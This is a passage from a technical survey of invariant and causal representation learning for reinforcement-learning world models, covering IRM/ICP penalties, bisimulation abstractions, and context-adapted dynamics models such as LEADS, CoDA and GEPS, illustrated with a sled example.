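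Choosing the strength of the penalty is the other obstacle, and different penalties respond to it differently. The phase theory in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an exact formula for the strength at which a quadratic penalty removes a feature, in a simplified model where the feature passes through two multiplied weights:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\omega - \omega}{s},$$

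where $a$ is the feature's covariance with the target, $s$ measures how much the feature varies between environments and $\omega$ is the ordinary penalty on large weights. Take $\omega = 0.1$, a shortcut with $a = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, and a stable feature with $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$. The shortcut disappears at $\lambda = 6.3$ and the stable feature at 48, so any strength between these removes one and keeps the other.

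Penalties that match feature distributions behave this way. V-REx only shrinks the shortcut, without a threshold. IRMv1 also shrinks it at first, but its higher-order terms have different signs, so the shortcut's weight can rise and fall as $\lambda$ grows and then drop sharply. Testing only a few values of $\lambda$ could easily give a misleading picture of this curve. Small simulations and experiments with shallow and deeper networks showed the same patterns, though at varying penalty strengths.

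A sharp threshold is useful only if the penalty measures the right kind of variation. For instance, a penalty that matches feature distributions would also remove the sled's push. Wang and colleagues tested a pair of features that each vary between environments but are stable in combination. Penalties that treated the features separately destroyed the useful combination, and none of the standard methods consistently kept it while removing a shortcut. A penalty with the correct sensitivities between features succeeded, but a finite set of training environments does not determine those sensitivities without further assumptions.

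The amount of data per environment matters too. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, stable features suffered at weaker penalties with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because sampling noise makes stable features look as though they vary. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for pooled training of the form

$$N \geq \frac{A}{\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{B}{\epsilon},$$

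where $N$ is the number of examples per environment, $E$ the number of environments and $\epsilon$ the acceptable excess error, while $A$ and $B$ depend on the loss, the confidence level and the complexity of the model. More environments reduce the number of examples needed from each, but never below $B/\epsilon$.

Zheng's proof wrongly assumes that the best single predictor for the pooled data does at least as well in total as the best predictors chosen separately for each environment. It does worse unless one predictor is best in every environment. In the sled example, the best flag weight differs between environments, so the pooled rule has an average excess error of about 0.007 however much data is used. The bound is therefore safest when the environments share an optimal predictor, but then pooled training has no conflict between environments for an invariance penalty to detect.

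## State abstractions that hold across environments

ICP and IRM start from a given target, such as the sled's next velocity, and look for inputs or features that predict it. An agent with a camera also has to work out which parts of the next observation are worth predicting. The next image of the frozen lake shows the sled, but also clouds and spectators, and predicting those does not help with steering. A state abstraction maps each observation to a smaller description that keeps what the agent needs to make decisions. Ideally, the same map works in every environment, including new ones.

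### Block MDPs and bisimulation

In a block MDP, the environment has a hidden state $s$, and the agent receives only an observation $x$. The hidden state changes according to $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and determines the reward, and an emission function $q(x \mid s)$ produces the observation. Two different hidden states never produce the same observation, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, and a perfect encoder could read the state from a single observation. A single camera frame does not show velocity, so each camera observation has to include several consecutive frames.

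In the 2020 paper on block MDPs by Zhang and colleagues, only the emission function $q_e$ differs between environments, and the block condition must hold across all environments jointly. For example, a sled ten metres away seen through one lens must not look exactly like a sled five metres away seen through another. If it does, any shared abstraction will misjudge the value of some states.

Everything else that affects the observation goes into a noise variable $\eta$. In the basic version, $\eta$ is independent from one step to the next. A relaxed version gives it its own dynamics, $p_e(\eta' \mid s, \eta)$, which may differ between environments and depend on the hidden state. The noise must never affect the hidden state or the reward. Clouds drifting across the picture and a shadow following the sled both satisfy this condition. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues,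 2025) uses a stricter version, the exogenous block MDP, in which the noise evolves entirely on its own, so it still allows the clouds but rules out the shadow.

Bisimulation defines when two states are interchangeable. A way of grouping states is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$,

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G \mid s_1, a) = P(G \mid s_2, a) \ \text{ for every group } G.$$

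The second condition compares the probabilities of reaching groups of states, not individual states. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot. Two kitchens with different wallpaper never lead to the same next state, because the wallpaper stays different, but they can lead to the same group if the groups depend only on where the dishes are and how dirty they are. The reward condition is also necessary because a map that puts all states into one group would trivially satisfy the second condition.

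An abstraction whose groups form a bisimulation is called a model-irrelevance abstraction. In a block MDP family, the map from each observation to its hidden state is such an abstraction in every environment. A suitable abstraction therefore always exists, but it is difficult to find without access to the hidden states.

The sled with an unseen wind does not fit the block MDP framework. The flag carries information about the wind, so two observations with the same push but different flag readings lead to different distributions of the next velocity. They are not bisimilar, so a valid abstraction must keep the flag. But the meaning of a flag reading depends on the cloth, so no abstraction that keeps the flag is valid in both environments. Block MDPs allow for features that add nothing once the hidden state is known, such as wallpaper, but not for a proxy for a cause that the agent cannot observe.

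### The ancestors of the reward

The central theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies when the observation is already a list of variables and the hidden state consists of some of them. It makes three assumptions:

- The environments have the block structure described above.
- Given the current observation, the next values of different variables are independent of one another. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives a counterexample in which one coin flip sets two variables at every step.
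- Each environment results from a hard or soft intervention on a single variable.

Let $S$ be the set of ancestors of the reward, meaning every variable from which a chain of causal arrows leads to the reward. The theorem states that the abstraction that keeps $S$ and drops every other variable is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family.

The reward depends only on variables in $S$, so two states that agree on $S$ have the same expected reward. Every parent of a variable in $S$ is also in $S$, so the next values of the variables in $S$ depend only on their current values and the action. The interventions change only variables outside $S$, so these dynamics stay the same.

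In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart balances a pole, an agent needs more than the parents of the reward to predict its total reward. The reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Two states can have the same position and angle while the pole is swinging upwards in one and falling in the other. These states give the same reward now but different rewards later, so the agent also needs the velocities of the cart and the pole.

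Interventions must stay outside $S$, because an intervention on an ancestor would change the shared dynamics and the environments would no longer form a block MDP family. But ICP can only identify causes that vary. In the sled example, only the flag differed, and ICP returned nothing. The abstraction is therefore hard to find with ICP in the environments where it is valid.

Lyle, a co-author of the original paper, resolves this by allowing interventions on the ancestors during training and excluding them only from the test environments. Lyle also mentions a change to ICP that returns the largest invariant subset instead of the intersection. On the sled, this version gives the same results as choosing the best-predicting invariant subset. It finds the push when only the flag changes, but wrongly adds the flag when only the pushes change, so it needs an intervention on every spurious variable.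 It would also keep variables unrelated to the target, because their weight is zero in every environment.

Collecting data with different policies also varies the causes, and it leaves the dynamics unchanged.

Too little variation among the training environments leaves the abstraction undetermined. Suppose a lamp beside the lake is on in every training environment. An abstraction that includes the lamp is just as valid on the training data as one that leaves it out. If the lamp flickers at random in a new environment, only the abstraction that includes the lamp has different dynamics there.

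### Searching backwards from the reward

Zhang and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm for linear systems, which they call linear MISA (for model-irrelevance state abstraction). It applies ICP repeatedly:

1. Start with the reward as the only target.
2. Run ICP on a target to find its causes among the current variables.
3. Add these causes to $S$, and make each new one a target in turn.
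4. Stop when no targets remain.

In an example without wind, a sled's reward depends only on its position. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) on the reward returns the position. ICP on the next position returns the current position and velocity, and ICP on the next velocity returns the current velocity and the push, which is an action and not part of the state. The search therefore ends with position and velocity, and excludes the flag's angle even if it follows the velocity closely.

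With $n$ variables, each run of ICP uses the level $\alpha/n$ to limit the overall risk of including a false cause. For 20 variables and an overall level of 5 per cent, each run uses 0.25 per cent. ICP is already cautious, and the lower level makes it more likely to omit true causes. An omission can do more damage here than in a single regression. If ICP fails to find the velocity, the search also misses every ancestor that affects the reward only through the velocity. The algorithm also inherits ICP's restriction to linear relations and its exponential running time.

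The authors tested it on a system with three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

The reward was a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_3$ was an effect of $x_2$ that influenced nothing else. The algorithm selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ using three training environments with interventions on the noise terms. A linear predictor trained on these two variables had no generalisation error in test environments that fixed $x_3$ at new values, while the error of a linear predictor trained on all three variables grew with the value of $x_3$.

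This is a mild form of the problem. Given $x_1$ and $x_2$, $x_3$ adds no information, so with unlimited data its weight would be zero. In a finite sample the weight may be 0.01, which shifts the prediction by 10 when $x_3$ is set to 1,000. The design also has a weakness. An environment that changes $\varepsilon_1$ changes the mechanism of $x_1$, so strictly, ICP cannot use that environment when the target is the next value of $x_1$.

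### Learning the abstraction from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train neural networks to separate the shared state from everything else. A shared encoder $\phi$ and a shared transition model $f_s$ handle the part that should be the same everywhere. Each environment $e$ also has its own encoder $\psi^e$ and transition model $f_\eta^e$ for the rest, such as the background. A decoder $D$ combines the two predictions into the next image, and a reward model $\hat R$ uses only the shared features. Finally, a classifier $C$ predicts from the shared features which environment an image came from. The shared networks minimise

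$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(D(f_s(\phi(x),a),\, f^e_\eta(\psi^e(x),a)) - x'\big)^2 + \alpha_R\big(\hat R(\phi(x),a,\phi(x')) - r\big)^2 - \alpha_C\, H(C(\phi(x)))\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier is completely unsure. Training alternates between making the classifier more accurate and changing the encoder so that the classifier becomes less certain.

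If the classifier is flexible and each environment supplies the same amount of data, the encoder's best response is to give the shared features the same distribution in every environment. This kind of matching would reject the sled's push, and it differs from IRM's requirement of equal conditional means. It does no harm when the environments differ only in appearance and the agent visits the same hidden states equally often in each.

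The penalty does harm when the agent behaves differently across environments. Suppose one driver steers the sled to the left gate and another to the right gate, so that its position has mean $-1$ in one environment and $+1$ in the other, with variance 1 in both. A classifier can then identify the environment from the position alone 84 per cent of the time. The position affects both the reward and the next position, yet the encoder can lower the penalty only by encoding the position less precisely. IRM gives the encoder no such reason to discard it.

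Unlike the theorem, the loss also does not require the shared features to include all the ancestors of the reward. The reward model needs only the variables that determine the immediate reward, and the decoder can get the velocities from the environment-specific features. The velocities would then be missing in a new environment, which has no trained encoder of its own.

The experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite and ten random seeds. The first task was to learn a model of Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged robot runs, from images with two randomly chosen background colours. On two new background colours, the method had a lower prediction error than either the same method trained on one background or a single model trained on the merged data. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly, and the authors found IRM very brittle to tune. This was a favourable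 test for distribution matching, since the background was the only intended difference.

The second experiment changed the camera angle. An expert policy with direct access to the robot's joint positions and velocities supplied the actions, and the learner predicted them from images taken at two angles. On a third angle, every method's error grew during training. It grew much more slowly with the invariant features, so these features reduced overfitting to the training angles but did not eliminate it.

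In the third experiment, the agent learned the abstraction while learning to swing up the pole in CartPole. It received an extra input, a copy of one state variable multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. Noise was added to the true variable but not to the copy, which gave the agent more reason to rely on the copy. The setup also included an environment identifier. The difference between training and test performance was far smaller with the invariant features than with ordinary training on the merged data or with IRM applied to the value estimates.

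Ordinary training failed in the test even without the added noise. The true variable was then as informative as its copy, so a statistical advantage of the copy can't explain the failure. A network with two equally good inputs may use both. Lyle points out that this experiment was harder than the other two because a policy that is still learning may visit different states in different environments, and matching distributions can then remove useful features.

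Lyle contrasts the two or three environments that can be enough here with the many thousands that other researchers found standard agents needed. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the environments share hidden dynamics, which was not guaranteed for the game levels used in the other work.

### Distances between states

Exact bisimulation is too strict for continuous states, because two sled positions a millimetre apart lead to slightly different futures and so belong to different groups. A bisimulation metric replaces the groups with a distance. For a fixed policy it has the form

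$$d(x_1, x_2) = c_R\,|r_1 - r_2| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1), P(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, since $W_d$ measures those movements with $d$ itself. Several methods train an encoder so that the distance between two feature vectors matches $d$.

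In theory, the original bisimulation metric removes distractions. Luo and colleagues prove that it assigns zero distance to any two observations that differ only in exogenous noise. The version for a fixed policy, which takes less computation, has the same property if the policy ignores the noise. MICo, another popular variant, generally lacks this property unless both the policy and the transitions are deterministic.

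Luo and colleagues tested how much the metric contributes in practice by comparing five such methods with simpler baselines on 20 tasks with state inputs and 14 with images, in 370 configurations. They also measured directly how well each encoder filtered out the noise. The metric loss had a marginal benefit when it alone trained the encoder. SimSR, the best method on the state inputs, did well largely because it also predicted its own next features and normalised them.

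DeepMDP, which predicts the reward and its own next features but doesn't use a bisimulation metric, was a surprisingly strong baseline. Its two prediction tasks correspond to the two conditions of bisimulation, so training on those conditions directly seems to achieve most of what the metric was supposed to add. The study also found that greyscale background videos, a common test of robustness, made the tasks only slightly harder, so good results with them are weak evidence of a useful abstraction.

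### A separate abstraction for each variable

If every state variable affects the reward, the ancestor theorem gives no simplification at all. A robot's joint positions and velocities are often like this. But each variable's next value may still depend on only a few of the others, and Tomar and colleagues use this sparsity within a single task. Their abstraction $\phi_i$ groups two states together exactly when they give the same distribution for the next value of variable $i$:

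$$\phi_i(x_1) = \phi_i(x_2) \iff P(x_i' \mid x_1, a) = P(x_i' \mid x_2, a) \ \text{ for every } a.$$

It does not depend on the reward, so a new goal does not invalidate it, but it requires the same independence between next values as the ancestor theorem.

Their toy example has three variables, each an integer from −10 to 10 that depends only on its own previous value. There are $21^3 = 9{,}261$ states, and a model that estimates each state's transitions separately needs data from all of them. The abstraction for one variable has 21 groups, each combining 441 states. The model can then predict transitions from combinations of values that are not in its data, as long as each individual value is. ICP needed about 1,000 samples from each of three policies to find the right parents, and the resulting estimates converged to the true transition probability much sooner than the state-by-state estimates.

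Tomar and colleagues found some evidence that irrelevant inputs harm prediction in more realistic systems. They trained networks to predict the position of a simulated humanoid's left knee. Removing the shoulder and elbow from the inputs lowered the error, and removing the hip and knee gave the highest error. They chose by hand which joints to remove, so the test supports the premise of sparsity but gives little evidence about whether an algorithm can find the sparse structure.

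For neural networks, their method replaces ICP with a penalty on disagreement between two models, and they acknowledge that this does not always find the right parents. They trained agents on four simulated robots, using the resulting model to predict three, four or five steps ahead. After 200,000 steps, the agent with the penalty had the higher average score in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Only two of the differences were more than twice their standard error: 2,222 against 828 for a four-legged robot with four-step predictions, and 6,602 against 4,305 for the cheetah with five-step predictions. The gains may be larger for longer predictions because small errors accumulate, but the pattern is uncertain with ten seeds per comparison.

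### Invariance chosen by the designer

A designer can decide in advance what is irrelevant instead of inferring it from several environments. The usual method is augmentation, which alters training images in ways that should not matter, such as by blurring them or shifting their colours. The encoder then learns to give the original and the altered image similar features. This works with data from a single environment and needs no environment labels.

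*Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features* describes such alterations as interventions on an image's style, and calls the features that stay the same under them causal. This description is accurate only if the designer is right about what counts as style. For example, an encoder that ignores colour is useful for avoiding furniture but dangerous when an agent has to respond to traffic lights. The training data provides no test of the designer's choice, whereas ICP can at least reject a set of variables if their relation to the target changes across environments.

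Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, in *ReCoRe*, develop the same approach for indoor navigation. Their contrastive loss draws together the features of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart the features of different images. The model must also predict the distance to every visible surface, which does not depend on colour or texture. The robot needs a depth sensor for this during training but not afterwards. They trained on five simulated homes and tested on three others with new textures, with these results after 500,000 steps:

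| Model | Success in new homes (%) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 (a standard world model) | 1.5 |
| DreamerV2 with altered images | 13.0 |
| ReCoRe without the contrastive loss, with altered images | 22.1 |
| ReCoRe without depth prediction | 0.8 |
| ReCoRe predicting the image instead of depth | 19.2 |
| DreamerV2 on features from a large pretrained vision model | 50.0 |
| ReCoRe | 59.7 |

The contrastive loss did not help without another task to constrain the features. Poudel and colleagues attribute this to such world models training the policy separately, so that its errors never correct the encoder. Combining the loss with the other task worked far better than using either alone. Part of the advantage over DreamerV2 probably comes from the depth measurements, which DreamerV2 did not have.

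Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, apply the invariance to the transition model as well. A distraction that slightly shifts the encoding of the first image can grow into a large error when the model predicts many steps from its own predictions. Their method therefore starts half of the predictions from a heavily altered image, with another picture laid over it. At every later step, the predicted features must match the encoding of the real image at that time, which has undergone only a small shift:

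$$\big\lVert d_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(z^{w}_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the transition model, $\hat z_t$ is the current features, and $z^w_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the slightly shifted next image. After the first step, $\hat z_t$ comes from the model's own predictions. sg means that the target stays fixed during the gradient step, so the encoder cannot reduce the error by moving it. A second loss keeps the encodings of lightly and heavily altered versions of the same image close together.

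Park, Myung and colleagues trained all agents on clean images and tested them on seven kinds of distraction, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. On six control tasks, their method scored 778 on average, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the model it builds on, and 752 for the best rival, which has no transition model. On four robot-arm tasks, their method scored 132, compared with 40 for TD-MPC2 and 92 for the best rival. When the highest and lowest quarters of the robot-arm results are excluded, the lead over the best rival shrinks to 59 against 51, and the confidence intervals overlap. The improvement over TD-MPC2 is clear, but the advantage over the best rival on robot-arm tasks is less certain than the averages suggest.

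The type of alteration mattered less than how the method used it. Replacing the overlaid picture with other kinds of alteration preserved most of the robustness, but heavily altering every image instead of half of them cut the control-task score to 48 per cent of the full method's. This fits the idea that the model needs a stable target as well as varied inputs.

### What an invariant abstraction can still miss

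An encoder can also discard too much. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a transition model can predict its own features perfectly even when the encoder has merged the outcomes of different actions. If pushing the sled left and pushing it right lead to the same feature vector, that vector is easy to predict but useless for steering. The paper proposes an extra task, predicting the action from the features before and after it, which is impossible if the outcomes have merged. The benefit of this task grew sharply when the same physical trajectories were shown with more varied appearances.

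Robustness to changes in appearance also varies between tasks. *PhyLatent* (2026) trains features to represent physical quantities that matter for planning. In a task with a cube, its success rate stayed 18 percentage points above the baseline's when the background changed and 20 points above when the textures changed. Under the same changes, its success rate fell sharply in a two-room task and a reaching-arm task. The training signal in the two-room task covered only the agent's position, so it did not prevent the encoder from mixing in other information from the scene.

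Distractors that move like the target object are harder still to filter out. In *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), models trained in clean scenes did not perform well when the test scenes contained several moving objects that resembled the target. These objects obey the same physical laws in every environment, so an invariance test cannot rule any of them out. The method therefore adds a task description, which selects the relevant object before the transition model makes its prediction. With this addition, planning with a transition model trained only on clean scenes worked about as well as planning with one trained with the distractors present.

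## Models that share some mechanisms and let others differ

Suppose the sled's mass is 1 in one environment and 2 in another. Without wind, only the push $F$ moves the sled, and the next velocity is $V' = F/m$, so a push of 1 produces a velocity of 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. ICP would still reject the push because its coefficient differs between environments, and the only multiple of $F$ with no IRMv1 penalty in either environment is zero. A block MDP rules this out by requiring the same hidden dynamics in every environment.

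Yin, Ayed and colleagues (2021) conclude in *LEADS* that invariant learners are unsuited to environments whose dynamics differ, because the best regression function differs too. Predictions need the part of the dynamics specific to each environment as much as the common part. An alternative is to share most of the model between tasks and fit the rest to each one.

### The sparse-change assumption

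Old tasks help with a new one only if something carries over. The usual assumption is that few mechanisms change at a time. If $C_e$ is the set of variables whose mechanisms differ in environment $e$, the transition law is

$$P^e(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i \notin C_e} P(s'_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i) \prod_{i \in C_e} P^e(s'_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i),$$

and $C_e$ is small. Full invariance is the case in which $C_e$ is always empty. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this sparsity as a property of causal systems and infer that a few samples should be enough to adapt. That mechanisms can change separately is part of what makes them mechanisms. That only a few do change is a claim about the tasks, and it can be false. Moving the sled from a lake to a snowy hill changes the friction, the slope and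 the wind together.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of variables. If the sled's position and velocity follow $x' = x + v$ and $v' = F/m$, a new mass changes only the second equation. If an encoder stores $p = x + v$ and $q = x - v$ instead, the same system becomes $p' = p + F/m$ and $q' = p - F/m$, and a new mass changes both equations.

Many methods use a looser version, in which the change is a small correction or depends on a few numbers. A change can fit one version but not the other. Changing gravity changes only one number, but it affects how every object falls. A new surface may change only the friction, but the friction at each spot may need its own number.

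Tasks can also share something useful that is not a mechanism, such as an average of several mechanisms. Good results on a new task are therefore weak evidence that the shared part is causal.

### A shared function plus a correction

LEADS gives each environment its own differential equation, made of a common function $f$ and a correction $g_e$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g_e(x).$$

This alone does not determine $f$, because the corrections can make up for any choice. With $f = 0$, for example, the method amounts to training a separate model for each environment. Yin and colleagues therefore look for the smallest corrections that fit the data:

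$$\min_{f,\,g} \sum_e \left( \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Omega(g_e) + \sum_i \int_0^T \left\lVert \frac{dx^{e,i}_t}{dt} - (f + g_e)(x^{e,i}_t) \right\rVert^2 dt \right)$$

The index $i$ runs over the recorded trajectories. For neural networks, $\Omega$ measures how large the correction's output gets and how steeply it varies. In a new environment, $f$ stays frozen and training adjusts only a new correction.

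If $\Omega$ is strictly convex, only one split fits the data exactly with the smallest total penalty, but its shared part, $f$, need not be a law of nature. In linear systems with a squared penalty, $f$ is the average of the environments' dynamics. For the two loaded sleds, the average is $0.75F$, the rule for a mass of 4/3, which neither sled has. Adding a third sled of mass 2 would change the average to $0.67F$.

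Averaging also keeps spurious features. In the original sled environments, with the wind and the two cloths, the best flag weights were 1/2 and 2/5, so averaging them would make the shared part $F + 0.45G$. On a sled with the flag reversed, this rule has an error of 2.3 before adaptation. With enough data from that sled, the correction turns it into the best rule there, $F - \tfrac{1}{2}G$.

The experiments used three simulated systems: a predator and its prey, a chemical reaction that spreads through space, and a fluid flow. The table gives the mean squared error on test trajectories from the training environments:

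| Method | Predator–prey | Reaction–diffusion | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all environments | 0.508 | 0.0143 | 0.0731 |
| One model per environment | 0.0080 | 0.0064 | 0.0110 |
| Shared part and corrections, no penalty | 0.0031 | 0.0055 | 0.0071 |
| LEADS | 0.0012 | 0.0021 | 0.0060 |

A single model does badly throughout, as expected when no single rule is right for every environment. The standard deviations are often about as large as the errors, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The predator–prey models were trained on only one trajectory of 20 points from each of ten environments. Sharing helps most with so little data, because $f$ is fitted to data from every environment, while each correction is fitted only to data from its own.

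In new predator–prey environments, the shared part $f$ could not predict the trajectories alone. With a newly trained correction, the model soon beat the best result of a model trained from scratch. So $f$ was reusable, but these tests give no evidence that it was a mechanism by itself.

### Shifting the weights along a small context

A correction that is itself a neural network has many weights to fit. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, replace it with a context vector $\xi^e$ of at most two numbers in their experiments. Their method, CoDA, computes all the weights of the network for environment $e$ as

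$$\theta^e = \theta^c + W\xi^e.$$

The weights $\theta^c$ and the matrix $W$ are common to all environments. Training fits them together with the contexts by minimising

$$\sum_e \left( \mathcal{L}(\theta^c + W\xi^e, \mathcal{D}^e) + \lambda \lVert W\xi^e \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on the data $\mathcal{D}^e$, and the second term keeps each environment's weights close to the common ones. For a new environment, $\theta^c$ and $W$ stay frozen, and only the context needs fitting.

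Using such a small context has some theoretical support. If the equations depend linearly on $d$ varying physical parameters, the gradients of the loss at $\theta^c$ across all environments span at most $d$ dimensions. In the experiments, the context worked best when it had as many numbers as there were varying parameters. A smaller context could not represent all the differences, and a larger one did slightly worse.

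The next table compares LEADS with the version of CoDA that favours changing few weights. Each method had one trajectory from each new environment. The errors are mean squared errors, first in the training environments and then in new ones:

| System | LEADS | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey ($\times 10^{-5}$) | 3.7 / 47.6 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| Yeast glycolysis ($\times 10^{-4}$) | 31.4 / 113.8 | 2.2 / 1.9 |
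| Reaction–diffusion ($\times 10^{-3}$) | 2.9 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
| Fluid flow ($\times 10^{-4}$) | 14.0 / 28.6 | 8.4 / 9.7 |

With ten trajectories from each new predator–prey environment, LEADS improved to 19.4 and CoDA stayed at 1.2. Kirchmeyer and colleagues also tested 2,601 combinations of predator–prey parameters. The error was very low for combinations between the training environments, stayed low just outside them, and rose further away.

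They also compared the contexts with the true physical parameters and found a nearly linear relation. They fitted this relation on the training environments, where they knew the parameters, and used it to estimate the parameters of new environments. For the predator–prey system, the average error was 0.15 per cent within the range of the training environments and 0.73 per cent outside it. This is good evidence that the context tracks what changed. Since a new parameter value is an intervention on a mechanism, the accurate predictions also make the model causally correct, in the sense of Rezende and colleagues, for interventions near the training values. But these results don't show that the network represents separate mechanisms in separate places, because the context can shift every weight at once.

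A context can also tie two mechanisms together. Suppose the light sled had a normal flag ($c = 1$) and the heavy sled a reversed one ($c = -1$), with the wind blowing as before. The best weights on $(F, G)$ are $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for the light sled and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ for the heavy one, and a context learned from these two sleds can only move the weights along the line between those points. For a heavy sled with a normal flag, if the pushes have variance 1, the best point on that line gives the push a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.5. A planner would push about half as hard as it should because it would overestimate the effect of a push, and more data from the new sled would not help. Adding a second number to the context would solve the problem, but learning two directions takes at least three environments.

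CoDA's matrix $W$ has a column as long as the whole network for each number in the context. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, reduce this cost by changing each layer's weight matrix through a product of small matrices:

$$W^e_\ell = W_\ell + A_\ell\,\mathrm{diag}(c^e)\,B_\ell.$$

All layers use the same context $c^e$, which is again the only part fitted to a new environment. On a data set with 1,200 training environments and a context of eight numbers, GEPS had 4 million parameters and CoDA had 35 million. GEPS's error was about a twelfth of CoDA's in the training environments and less than half of CoDA's in new ones. The gains were less consistent on smaller problems. For a pendulum in new environments, GEPS and LEADS had similarly poor relative errors of 0.508 and 0.511.

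Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues also examined why pooled training fails here. The initial state alone does not show which version of the equation applies, and the accuracy of a pooled network given only that state hardly improved between 4 and 1,024 training environments. Several past states contain some of the missing information. When a pooled convolutional network received three past states of the reaction–diffusion system, its relative error in the training environments was 0.071, compared with 0.040 for GEPS. In new environments, after both had adapted to one trajectory, the error was 0.351 for the pooled network and 0.058 for GEPS. A history can therefore partly replace a context, but in this test it did so only in the training environments.

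If part of the equation is known, a model can adapt only its physical coefficients and keep the neural network fixed, which is closer to changing one identified mechanism. On the reaction–diffusion system, such a method had a relative error of 0.002 in new environments, compared with 0.008 for a version of GEPS that adapted both parts. On the pendulum, its error was higher than that version's, at 0.69 compared with 0.46.

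Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the frozen predictor in *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*. They object that LEADS, CoDA and GEPS adapt within a small set of weights that a designer chose in advance. Their method first trains 100 expert networks for each known environment. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, then learns to produce a complete set of weights from a short observation of a new environment, ten frames by default. The resulting network needs no further training, and the method's average accuracy was 10.78 per cent better than that of competing methods. The environments share a generator of networks, which makes a shared mechanism even harder to identify.

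### Trajectories without environment labels

All of these methods except the last fit a separate correction or context for each environment, so they need to know which trajectories belong together. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, infer the grouping with a method called DynaInfer. It starts with random networks for a chosen number $M$ of environments, which share some of their parameters, and alternates two steps:

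1. Assign each trajectory to the environment whose network predicts it with the lowest error.
2. Retrain the shared and specific parameters with these labels.

This procedure resembles k-means clustering, with networks in place of cluster centres. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss never rises from one round to the next if each retraining finds the minimum. Like k-means, the procedure can stop at a suboptimal solution, and the theorem does not guarantee that it finds the true labels.

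They tested it on the same three kinds of system as LEADS, with 36, 30 and 32 training trajectories from nine, three and four environments. With LEADS as the underlying model, the mean squared errors on new trajectories from these environments were:

| Labels | Predator–prey ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Reaction–diffusion ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Fluid flow ($\times 10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 7,410 | 960 | 67.1 |
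| Random | 7,380 | 936 | 65.8 |
| One per trajectory | 49 | 165 | 41.1 |
| Inferred | 7.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| True | 7.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

Inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones on two systems and better on the third. But with CoDA on the predator–prey system, the error was 18.3 with inferred labels and 3.2 with true ones. Accuracy tended to be best when $M$ equalled the true number of environments. Setting $M$ too high reduced accuracy only slightly, while setting it too low reduced it more.

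Labels that help prediction can still be bad for finding invariant relations. Suppose two groups of runs have the same dynamics, but the pushes are stronger in one group. Separating the groups would not improve DynaInfer's predictions, since one network predicts both equally well. Merging them, however, removes the difference that ICP needs to identify the push as a cause. The inferred labels would work better for runs with different cloths. A network that uses the flag predicts these runs differently, so the labels would preserve the variation that exposes the flag.

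Noise can also make one environment look like several. Suppose there is a single sled environment with $V' = F + h$, where the wind $h$ has variance 1, and each push is a separate trajectory. With $M = 2$, the error is lowest when pushes with a tailwind form one group and pushes with a headwind form the other. The two fitted rules are $F + 0.8$ and $F - 0.8$, and the error falls from 1 to 0.36. But the distribution of $V'$ given $F$ now differs between the groups, so ICP would reject the true cause. The group labels depend on the target, which violates ICP's condition on how to form environments. The lower error also wouldn't carry over to a new push, because its group is unknown until the sled has moved. This problem did not arise in the published tests because their trajectories came from noiseless equations. The risk is greatest when trajectories are short and noisy.

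### When one task's cause is another task's shortcut

In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) analyse a risk of sharing features in models that predict several labels at once. A shared encoder must keep every feature that any task needs, so a feature that is a cause in one task can become a shortcut in another. For example, the flag's angle can become a shortcut when the target is the sled's velocity.

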